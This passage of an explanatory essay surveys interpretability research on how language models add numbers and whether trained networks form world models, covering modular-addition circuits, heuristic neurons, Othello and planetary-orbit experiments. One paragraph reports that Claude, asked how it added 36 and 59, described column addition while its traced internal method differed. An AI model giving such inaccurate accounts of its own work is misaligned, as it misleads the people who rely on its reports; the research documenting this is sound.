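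The two views can also both be right about the same system, because a general learning procedure can produce many specialised methods. Freeborn suggests that deep learning often does this. On this hypothesis, a trained network understands parts of its subject, but its competence is spread over fragments that are each reliable within a limited area, rather than resting on a few principles that apply everywhere. Such a network could handle a new case only if one fragment happened to cover it or several could work together on it.

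## How do language models add numbers, and is it addition?

Addition is a good test of whether a trained network contains a general method or only fragments, because everyone knows how to add properly. Column addition, as in Levesque's pamphlet, works for numbers of any length. A network might use a quite different method and still be adding, provided the method works throughout some range of numbers without storing the answer to each question. Whether to call a mechanism an "algorithm" or a "trick" therefore depends on which numbers it covers and where it goes wrong.

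### How researchers identify a mechanism

A language model splits its input into tokens, such as words, parts of words or numbers, and represents each token as a long list of values. In most of the models discussed here, a number such as 36 or 226 is a single token. The lists pass through a series of layers, where components called attention heads copy information from one token to another, and units called neurons respond to particular patterns by adding to the values in the lists. After the last layer, the model scores every possible next token, and the token with the highest score is the most likely answer. Researchers can record all of this activity, but they can't tell what it means just by looking at it.

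Researchers usually begin by locating the activity in the model that matters for the answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the language model Llama 3 8B. A probe is a simple program that tries to read a particular fact from the activity at one point in the model, in this case the right answer to an arithmetic question. The probes could read the answer accurately only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onwards. The model therefore seems to produce the answer in its middle and later layers.

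A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers alter the activity and watch the output. They may switch off some neurons (ablation) or copy activity from one question into another (activation patching). Suppose they record one component's activity when the model answers "21 + 17 =", then give the model "226 − 68 =" and replace that component's activity with the recording. If 158 becomes less likely and 38 more likely, the component contributes to the answer.

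Researchers can also predict the new output. If they think a pattern of activity stands for 14, they can insert it into an unrelated sum and see whether the model answers 14. Pfungst did much the same when he moved his head on purpose and got Clever Hans to give whatever answer he chose.

### A clock with 113 hours

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, applied these methods to a small network that only added modulo 113. In this kind of addition the count returns to 0 after 112, as a clock starts again after 12, so 60 + 70 gives 17 (130 − 113). The network saw 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions during training.

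It learned to treat each number as an angle. To add five hours to ten o'clock, you can turn the hour hand to 10 and then turn it by another five hours, which brings it to 3. The network represents the number a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Here k is how many full turns the hand makes as the number goes from 0 to 113. The network then combines the angles for a and b with a formula from school trigonometry, and uses a similar one for the sine:

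cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score based on

cos(w(a + b − c))

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because turning back by c returns the hand to where it started.

A single hand is not reliable enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. The network uses five hands at once, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores. If all five count equally, the scores for three possible answers to 60 + 70 are as follows:

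| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The hand with k = 14 hardly distinguishes 25 from 17, because eight of its steps make almost one full turn. The hand with k = 35 points in nearly opposite directions for 25 and 17, so the total score for 25 is much lower. Only the right answer has the maximum score on all five hands.

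Nanda and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the network. Its errors increased when they removed any one of the five frequencies, but not when they removed the others. They also replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, which cut the loss, a measure of error, to about a fifth on questions that were not in its training data. The weighted sum therefore kept what the network used to get answers right and left out some of its noise.

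The network first memorised the training questions, soon answering all of them correctly but doing badly on the rest. Its accuracy on new questions rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation method had begun to form after about 1,400 passes, and that the jump came later, as training removed the memorised answers. Their training procedure penalised large settings, and the rotation method worked with smaller ones than memorising did. Without this penalty or something similar, the network never made the jump.

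The network has more than 200,000 adjustable settings, so it could easily have stored all 12,769 answers. That makes its switch to a general method more striking, and "algorithm" is clearly the right word for what it learned. But it handles only a small, fixed range of numbers. It cannot take 113 or any larger number as input, and a different modulus requires a new network. Choi would presumably treat it like the electronic adder for numbers of a fixed length, which computes sums without knowing addition.

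### Different accounts of the same circuit

A circuit is the set of parts of a network that together carry out a task, and researchers sometimes describe the same circuit differently. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reproduces the result for addition modulo 113 but interprets it more abstractly, as the network combining members of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its members. The numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113, and the ways of rearranging a row of objects form another. Both interpretations fit the numbers in the network, but they lead to different predictions about networks trained on other tasks.

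A network can also learn a different method for the same task. Zhong and colleagues called the method found by Nanda and colleagues the "Clock" and discovered another, the "Pizza", which works from half of the combined angle. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier work obtained different circuits by changing only the training settings. The circular representation seems more consistent across networks, since *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also finds it in a plain two-layer network. Even so, we can't infer from one network's algorithm which algorithm another network with the same scores uses.

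### Numbers as positions on several circles

A network trained only on sums might have little in common with one trained on ordinary text. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) therefore examined three general language models. On all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

In all three models they found that a number has a position on each of four circles and on a straight line. A circle and a line together make a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which means that positions repeat after that many numbers. On the circle with period 10, for instance, 6, 36 and 96 share a position. To add two numbers, a model can add their positions on each circle separately:

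| Period of the circle | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The circle with period 100 gives each number from 0 to 99 its own position, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The circle with period 2 helps to tell them apart because 94 and 96 are on the opposite side from 95. The line helps to separate 95 from 195, which share a position on every circle.

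To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced its activity for one of the numbers with the values their formula predicted. In the best layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's own activity. A formula with as many terms but no circles raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the result does not come from a formula flexible enough to fit anything.

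Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the stages of the calculation in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. They conclude that all three models use a form of the Clock, but they could not isolate the operation that turns two helices into one. They suspect this operation is the trigonometric formula, and report that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate it in the small network either.

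The evidence that these models represent numbers on circles is therefore stronger than the evidence about how they combine those numbers. Circles may also be only part of the representation. For dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, a general statistical summary of the model's activity worked better than the helix.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two sizes of Llama 3, but came to a different conclusion. They tested addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using numbers and answers up to 1,000 for Llama 3 8B. In that model, they picked the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers, separately for each operation, and could match 91% of them to simple rules. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in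 that range. Others respond when the first number is even.

No single rule is precise enough to give the answer, but several together can be. For 226 − 68, the rule about the range leaves 31 candidates. If another rule favours results that end in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 fit both, and a rule for a narrower range could leave only 158. Each neuron adds a little to the scores of some candidates rather than eliminating the others, and the right answer usually ends up with the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and say it is neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation.

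The researchers tested the claim by switching off all the neurons that followed one kind of rule. On questions to which the rule applied, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It generally fell less on other questions. In a second test, switching off neurons from several rules that applied to a particular question lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. The researchers could therefore predict from the numbers in a question which neurons the answer depended on.

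In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the neurons whose rules applied gave the right answer slightly less total support when the model was wrong, even though slightly more rules applied to those questions. A neuron that usually responds to even numbers, for instance, may miss some of them. Column addition done correctly has no such gaps, although a sound method running on noisy components might also make scattered errors.

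The heuristics also developed differently from the rotation method in the small network. Nikankin and colleagues examined published copies of Pythia saved between step 23,000 of its training, when it first did arithmetic well, and the last step, 143,000. The heuristics accumulated gradually and accounted for most of the model's accuracy throughout, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier mechanism.

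### Can both accounts be right?

The helix and the heuristics are partly two descriptions of the same activity. A single neuron that responds when the sum ends in 5 follows a rule of thumb, but ten such neurons, one for each last digit, would together mark the position of every sum on the circle with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use. Nikankin and colleagues accept that the models use features with regular periods but regard them as only part of the mechanism.

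What researchers look for also affects what they find. Nikankin and colleagues chose their types of rule by inspecting the neurons, and they acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model. Fitting waves to the neurons' activity carries a similar risk. To choose between the accounts, we need to know whether the neurons together form a scheme that covers every number in the range or an assortment of rules with gaps between them.

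### One adder for sums, months and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found such a scheme in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked a question such as "what month is six months after August?", the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. It handles weekdays and hours the same way. Earlier work had shown that language models represent the months on a circle of their own, so the model could instead have moved six places round that circle.

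Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by copying activity between questions. When they copied activity from the question about August into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. Such interventions never made the model name a month, and they gave the predicted number in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. Copying activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to produce "February".

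To add, the model relies heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%. When the researchers kept these 28 and switched off all the other neurons in the layer, accuracy fell only to 86%. The 28 form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes where the sum lies on its own circle. Two of the neurons distinguish odd from even numbers. Without those two, the model gives more probability to the numbers next to the right answer, as we would expect if the circles with short periods separate neighbouring numbers.

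When the model got a question about months wrong, it had often added correctly and then failed to turn the total into a month. It was right on 82% of questions about up to 12 months ahead, and most of its errors came when the answer fell in the following year. It also often failed on "twenty months after October". But when Feucht and colleagues copied activity from months questions it had got wrong into ordinary sums, they recovered the correct total, such as 30, in 63% of cases. The model is poor at explicit questions about remainders after division by 12, so it may convert totals into months by some less general method. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse that step.

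I would call this an algorithm for adding small numbers. It works out the sum of two numbers, though not by column addition, and it serves several kinds of question, whereas a stored list of months would not help with telling the time. The account is incomplete. The researchers probably missed some neurons with long periods, because the drop from 95% to 86% came mostly from sums of two large numbers. To steer the model to a different total, they had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal, which suggests that other parts of the model also affect the answer. They studied only one model, so others may work differently.

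Llama 3.1 splits numbers above 999 into several tokens, and some other models give every digit its own token, so these models need some way of combining the parts. A rule for carrying, like the one in Levesque's Book C, would do this, but none of these experiments shows whether the models have one. The models also had to answer immediately, which is harder than adding on paper. A model that writes out its working can add one column at a time.

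### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They used the method introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces parts of the model with a substitute that gives nearly the same results but is easier to interpret, then graphs which parts influenced the answer. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes the findings. One path through the model estimates that the total is around 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and indicates that the answer ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

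Neither path could find the answer alone, but together they can find it even when the rough estimate is somewhat off. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate from 91 to 99 leads to 95, while an estimate of 89 would lead to 85. The path for the last digit uses a memorised table of one-digit sums, as Levesque's pamphlet and most schoolchildren do. The main difference from the school method is that Claude uses the rough estimate, instead of a carried 1, to get 95 rather than 85.

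The part of the model that handles a 6 and a 9 is also active in some texts that contain no written sum. In one case, Claude was predicting the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal. The journal published its first volume in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. A stored answer to the question "36 + 59" would not have helped with this prediction. When the researchers replaced this part's activity with the activity for two 9s, the prediction changed to 1998.

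When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but the graph shows a different method. Claude could have learned the explanation from the many descriptions of column addition in its training text, none of which describes its own internal activity. This is a problem for Ortiz's suggestion that programs should explain their choices, because a good explanation may show only that a model knows how to explain. People who explain how to do something can usually do it, and normally do it that way. Queloz and Beckmann warn that we can't assume the same of a language model.

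The graph is limited evidence. It covers one sum, the substitute only approximates the model, and whatever the substitute misses goes into error terms that nobody can interpret. Combining the estimate with the last digit would work for any two-digit numbers if the estimate were always close enough, but a single graph can't show how often that happens.

### Levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that findings like these count against the view that language models only match superficial patterns in text. They compare that view to treating a model as a real-world approximation of Block's machine. In their opinion, training a model to predict the next word tells us little about how it makes the predictions. They distinguish three levels of understanding:

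- **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet has an internal feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures.
- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects such features into facts, for example that Michael Jordan is a basketball player.
- **Principled understanding** replaces many separate facts with a rule that covers them all, as the small network did when it gave up its memorised sums for rotations.

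They think understanding is mainly a matter of grasping connections, so each level of their scale connects more than the one before. People who think understanding requires something else, such as consciousness, will not accept the scale as a measure of it, but the scale can still help them describe what a model has learned.

According to a criterion that Beckmann and Queloz credit to Yetman and others, a feature represents something only if it helps to cause the relevant behaviour and the model uses it in a way that explains the model's success. A feature that accompanied mentions of the bridge without affecting what the model does would not meet this criterion. The bridge feature does affect behaviour, since Claude claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge when researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum.

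Yetman's criterion also gives us a reason not to treat these models as lookup tables. Each entry in a table of sums affects only one answer, so changing the entry for 36 + 59 would not change the answer to 36 + 60. Llama uses the neurons that distinguish odd totals from even ones for both sums and questions about months, and switching those neurons off affects many answers in a predictable way. This argument applies only to abilities that researchers have examined. The same model may recite a poem from memory, and Beckmann and Queloz accept that memorised text and rules of thumb exist alongside the more general mechanisms.

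### Several mechanisms at once

Queloz and Beckmann develop this last point in their 2026 paper by comparing a language model to a jury with new members every day, who read the notes left on a table and add their own. Some jurors are experts and others judge witnesses by their manner, but the jury gives a single verdict. Queloz and Beckmann call this polyphony, and they think several familiar inferences about understanding are unsafe because of it.

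Claude's estimate of 92 is inexact by itself, but combined with the last digit it gives the exact answer. We therefore have to judge the combination rather than each part, and a system's reliance on a crude rule does not show that it cannot understand what it is doing. Nor does the word "heuristics" in Nikankin and colleagues' title settle the matter. Whether the bag of heuristics amounts to addition depends on how it performs across the whole range of inputs, because a combination of rules can also have gaps.

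A wrong answer also doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. Queloz and Beckmann cite a study of models that made mistakes in balancing brackets. The models had reliable mechanisms for the task, but less reliable ones outweighed them. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that something similar may explain the model that defined an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then chose a word that did not rhyme, but nobody has examined that model's internals to check.

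One proposal is that a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if it contains mechanisms that reflect the structure of the task well enough to be reliable, the case activates them correctly, and they control the output. Understanding can then be deep but have little influence on behaviour. Llama's errors about months are a mild example, since the correct total is often present in the model but does not lead to the correct month.

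This definition would be too generous if it let us excuse any failure by supposing that a bad mechanism had overridden a good one. Researchers can test that explanation by finding the good mechanism, strengthening it and checking whether the answers improve, as they did with the brackets. Without that evidence, repeated failure is still a good reason to doubt that a model has the ability.

Polyphony also makes interpretability harder. Queloz and Beckmann report that a group led by Chen searched the older model GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a task without the rest. The group discouraged each search from reusing connections and found several sets that had little in common. So when researchers find a circuit that can do a task, the model may have others. If they switch that circuit off and the answers stay the same, another may have taken over.

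The arithmetic studies cover only a small part of what models do, and every language model in them dates from 2024 or earlier. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, interpretability is still far from explaining all the behaviour of such systems. Queloz and Beckmann reply that trusting a model with one kind of task does not require a complete account of the model. They also cite evidence that larger models tend to generalise better, but accept that a model may be able to form a general method and still not rely on it.

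## Do accurate predictions show that a system has a model of the world?

A world model is an internal representation of how a domain works that a system uses to predict or plan. A system needs only the two numbers to add 36 and 59, but it may also need a world model to predict where a planet will be next month. The history of astronomy suggests that good predictions do not prove that a system has a world model.

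In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which is one of two fixed points inside the curve. This let astronomers predict the planets' positions accurately, but it did not explain why planets move that way. Decades later Isaac Newton supplied a law that produces the ellipses. The sun and a planet attract each other with a force

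F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. The same law applies to cannonballs, tides and spacecraft (MIT, *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, 2025).

For one planet and a much heavier sun, Kepler's ellipse and Newton's law give the same positions, so the predictions alone can't show which one an astronomer used, but answers to other questions can. For example, a planet ten times heavier would follow practically the same orbit, but the sun would pull it ten times as hard, which can't be worked out from the ellipse. Planets also pull slightly on each other, so real orbits are not exact ellipses. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846 by calculating what could be pulling Uranus off its expected path.

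### A board inside a network trained on moves

The best-known evidence that a network can form a world model from sequences alone comes from Othello, a game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the opposing discs they enclose. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on 20 million lists of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or any picture of the board. Its top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers left out every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, so memorised games could not explain the result. A probe could read the contents of the squares from the network's activity with as few as 1.7% errors, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. When the researchers altered the activity so that one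 disc changed colour, the predicted moves changed to match the new board, with 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. This worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that the network records discs as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white. But late in a game it often finds the legal moves before it has computed the whole board, so it probably has other ways of finding them too.

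*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a mapping of a world, "ideally a homomorphism", meaning one that preserves the world's structure. For example, if two lists of moves lead to the same board, a network with a model of the board should treat them alike in other tasks as well as in predicting a legal move.

### Training a network on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits has moved from describing them, as Kepler did, to explaining them with general laws, as Newton did. They generated 10 million imaginary solar systems, each with one sun and up to ten planets, varying the masses and the shapes of the orbits and leaving out the planets' weak pull on each other. Each system became a sequence of 1,000 observations, spaced a week apart in half the sequences and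 six months apart in the rest. They divided each axis of the map into 7,000 bins, so that the network could predict the next bin much as a language model predicts the next word.

The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with 109 million adjustable settings. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

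Every orbit in the training data was an exact ellipse, because Vafa and colleagues calculated the positions with Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. This was a legitimate shortcut, since the result agrees with Newton's law for a single planet. But a network could fit the training data as well by learning ellipses as by learning forces.

### The inductive bias probe

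A few examples always fit more than one rule. Someone who learns that 2 becomes 4 might guess that the rule is to double the number, square it or add 2. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some of the possible rules over others. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network with a world model should tend towards rules that depend on the state of that world.

Their simplest world is a row of positions, which Vafa compares to a frog on lily pads. The frog starts on pad 1 and calls out "right", "left" or "stay" as it goes, and the network learns to predict the calls. The inductive bias probe then works as follows:

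1. The researchers choose a world model to test for and work out the state behind each sequence. "Right" and "right, right, left" both leave the frog on pad 2, while "right, right" leaves it on pad 3.
2. They invent a small task whose answers depend only on the state. Here they label each pad 0 or 1 at random and take 100 sequences with the labels of their final pads.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples, which means training it a little further, and record its answers for new sequences.
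4. They repeat this with new random labels and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.
5. They compare the answers for pairs of sequences, using two scores:

Respecting state = P(same answer | same state)

Distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

They rescale both scores so that 0 means no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They need both because a network that answered 0 every time would score 1 for respecting the state without distinguishing any pad from another. The networks did well with two or three pads, but their scores fell as the number rose to five.

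The state of a solar system consists of masses, relative positions and velocities, so in each invented task the network had to predict a weighted sum of these numbers. The researchers compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have given similar answers for two orbits whenever the oracle did. Instead, it often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

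### A different law for each sample

Vafa and colleagues also tested directly whether the network had learned gravity. They fine-tuned it on the true forces at 1% of the points in the orbits of our solar system and had it predict the forces at the rest. Its predictions were poor, although an oracle that used the two known points with the most similar states did well.

They then fine-tuned the network on force strengths from a larger collection of 10,000 systems. To find the law behind its predictions, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples, which they call galaxies:

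| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance, so doubling the distance would not change the force. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times when run on the oracle's answers.

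Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But the five formulas shouldn't be taken literally, because they all describe the same fine-tuned network, and the samples are random selections from one set of test systems. The search probably returned a different formula each time because there was no simple law to find. This is good evidence that the network did not apply Newton's law, but not that it contains five different laws.

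The oracle had an advantage over the network because it received the planets' masses. The network could not work out a planet's mass from the positions, since the mass has almost no effect on the orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including the true force at two points of each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. In the test on our own solar system, they also removed the masses from the problem by scaling the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. The network still failed. It also failed after they retrained it on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do reveal their masses. This time they recovered the formula m₁/e^r, which, like the true force, gets smaller with distance.

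The results for Othello are less clear. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network, and all of them predicted a legal move more than 99% of the time. The transformer scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. A transformer not trained on moves scored 0.71 and 0.84, so the training seems not to have helped. But the transformer trained on moves was much better at learning to answer new questions about the board, such as which colour had more discs, where it reached 95.6% accuracy compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. The probe therefore seems to miss something useful that the network had learned.

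The network may have learned a partial version of the board. Networks tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same legal moves. Networks fine-tuned to reproduce the whole board often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. This fits with the finding that altering the network's representation of the board changes its moves, since a representation can control the moves without being complete enough for every other purpose.

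### What the reply changed

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked why the transformer had failed to learn forces, and made three changes to the training.

Liu and colleagues first examined the bins. Vafa and colleagues' network gave each bin its own list of values, chosen at random before training, so neighbouring bins started out unrelated. From these lists, Liu and colleagues could recover the true positions with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. A network needs accurate positions to work out the distance to the sun, which it needs to work out the force. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might store positions in a form their probe could not read, which seems likely given how well it predicted orbits.

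In smaller experiments, the error in the recovered positions followed a regular pattern:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by about 2.5, while doubling the amount of training data divides it by about 2.2. Liu and colleagues therefore dropped the bins and gave the network ordinary coordinates.

With coordinates, small errors grew when the network predicted many steps ahead, because it had to use its own earlier predictions, and eventually the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Bins limit this drift because every prediction has to be one of a fixed set of positions. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct for it. With a suitable amount of noise, coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of data they tried.

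Their last change was to the context length, the number of past positions the network can use. Newton's law needs only two:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + pull × (time step)²

Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a sun at (0, 0), in units that make the sun's pull at that distance equal to 1. One time step of 0.2 ago, the planet was at (0.980, −0.199), and it is now at (1, 0). Without the pull, it would repeat its last movement and reach (1.020, 0.199). The pull moves it 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is back on the circle. Kepler's method, by contrast, fits an ellipse to many past positions and continues along the curve.

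Liu and colleagues then used probes to look for forces and for the dimensions and direction of the ellipse:

| Past positions available | R² for forces | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

An R² of 0.9 leaves 100 times as much variation unexplained as an R² of 0.999, so the difference between them is larger than it looks. The network with a short context represented forces precisely, and the one with a long context did so for ellipses.

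The network with the long context also made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Researchers who judged the two networks by accuracy alone would therefore choose the Keplerian one over the Newtonian one.

### Is the failure a failure of transformers?

Liu and colleagues showed that a transformer can represent gravitational forces, so whether a network fails to do so depends on the set-up. They also found networks that represented orbits as ellipses, but these were trained with coordinates and noise, so the finding doesn't establish that Vafa and colleagues' original network did the same.

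The reply also used an easier problem. Each system had one planet, and the sun's mass was always the same, so the force depended only on the planet's position. In the original data, the masses varied, so the force depended on them too. Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe on their own networks, so we don't know whether the Newtonian network would apply its forces to a new task.

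The conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* presents the changes as general assumptions that contain little knowledge of the law. This is fair for the coordinates and the noise. But Liu and colleagues tried a context length of two because they knew that Newton's law needs two positions. Scientists looking for an unknown law would not know which length to choose, and if they chose by accuracy, they would choose the wrong one.

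Transformers may still be poorly suited to this kind of calculation. In *Physics 1 -- Attention can't exactly simulate uniform linear motion*, Liu considers a planet with no force on it, whose next position is twice its current position minus its previous one. An attention layer cannot reproduce even this rule exactly, although an ordinary layer of neurons that receives both positions easily can. A close approximation may be enough in practice, as the network with the short context suggests.

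### Small networks and frontier models

MIT presented Vafa and colleagues' work under a headline about large language models, but the main experiments used small networks trained on a single kind of sequence. Nothing in their training required the concept of force. The most capable models available have been trained on enormous amounts of text that includes Newton's law and many problems that use it. Encouraging results from small networks call for the same caution. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) cites the Othello network as evidence that predicting text may give language models implicit world models, but ordinary text describes a far more complicated world than a list of moves does.

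Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. For each of five solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them. They labelled the forces only as "outcomes" and asked the models to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law of gravitation from them.

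The task could be solved with Newton's law of gravity. In the published example, the sun is at the origin, and the outcome is 0.00002908 when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). Multiplying this outcome by the squared distance, about 728, gives 0.0212. Another of the given outcomes gives the same figure, as the inverse-square law requires. Dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at the last position, about 657, gives a prediction of 0.0000323. The models could probably all have stated the law, so their failure resembles that of the models that defined a rhyme scheme but could not use it. However, they also had to guess that the outcomes were forces and write out hundreds of numbers, so the test measured more than their understanding of gravity.

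Newer models do better when they can experiment. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests models in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. A model places particles, observes how they move, and submits both an explanation and a program that predicts new movements. It must do well on both to pass. The best of eleven models passed about half of the worlds, and consistently failed where something was hidden, such as an unseen kind of particle. The model with the most accurate predictions did not have the best explanations, so large models too can predict better without explaining better. The explanation scores are less certain than the prediction errors, because another language model marked the explanations against a rubric written by people.

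Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, did not tell the models that there was an altered physical law to find. GPT-6 Astra discovered the law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of runs, and the other eleven models never did. When given an explicit task and a clue, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 28.6% of runs. Some of the unguided runs therefore failed because the model did not investigate, and those failures tell us little about what it could work out if it tried. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, saw a ball start moving for no apparent reason and carried on with its original plan.

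These experiments look for a world model in what a language model writes, whereas the studies of orbits and Othello looked for one in what a network had learned during training. A frontier model might have no internal mechanism for gravity and still write a correct simulation of it, just as GPT-5.6 Sol wrote programs for the rules of unfamiliar games. Such programs are easier to inspect than a network, but they can be hard to judge. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports that only 28 of 134 valid models of games exactly matched the reference, and that most of the differences were additions. When five language models all differed from the reference on the same game, the likely reason was that the game could reasonably be described in several ways.

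### Would people pass the probe?

Liu points out in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that almost anyone can predict the flight of a ball, but few people do it by solving Newton's equations. They probably extend a familiar curve, which is just as accurate for this purpose and much quicker. Liu concludes that world models are not unique, and that several may work equally well for a network trained on a single task.

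Many people who are good at catching balls would surely do badly if they had to fill in a table of forces, though Vafa and colleagues did not test people. Kepler would have failed too, since he died before Newton was born. His failure would show that he lacked Newton's mechanics, but not that he had no model of the solar system, because the probe tests only for the world model the researchers choose. A fairer test of a Keplerian network would use invented tasks that depend on the length and width of the ellipse, which neither group of researchers tried.

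Vafa's answer, in MIT's account, is that Newton's ideas could "generalize to new tasks", which is an advantage even over a rule of thumb that works well. Someone who has learned to catch on Earth would misjudge a ball on the moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, but Newton's law needs only the new value for gravity. Liu accepts that more varied training could push networks towards learning laws like Newton's. Extending an ellipse works for a single planet but fails for chaotic motion, while Newton's law covers both, so training a network to predict both would favour learning forces.

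## What do success and failure on unfamiliar problems show?

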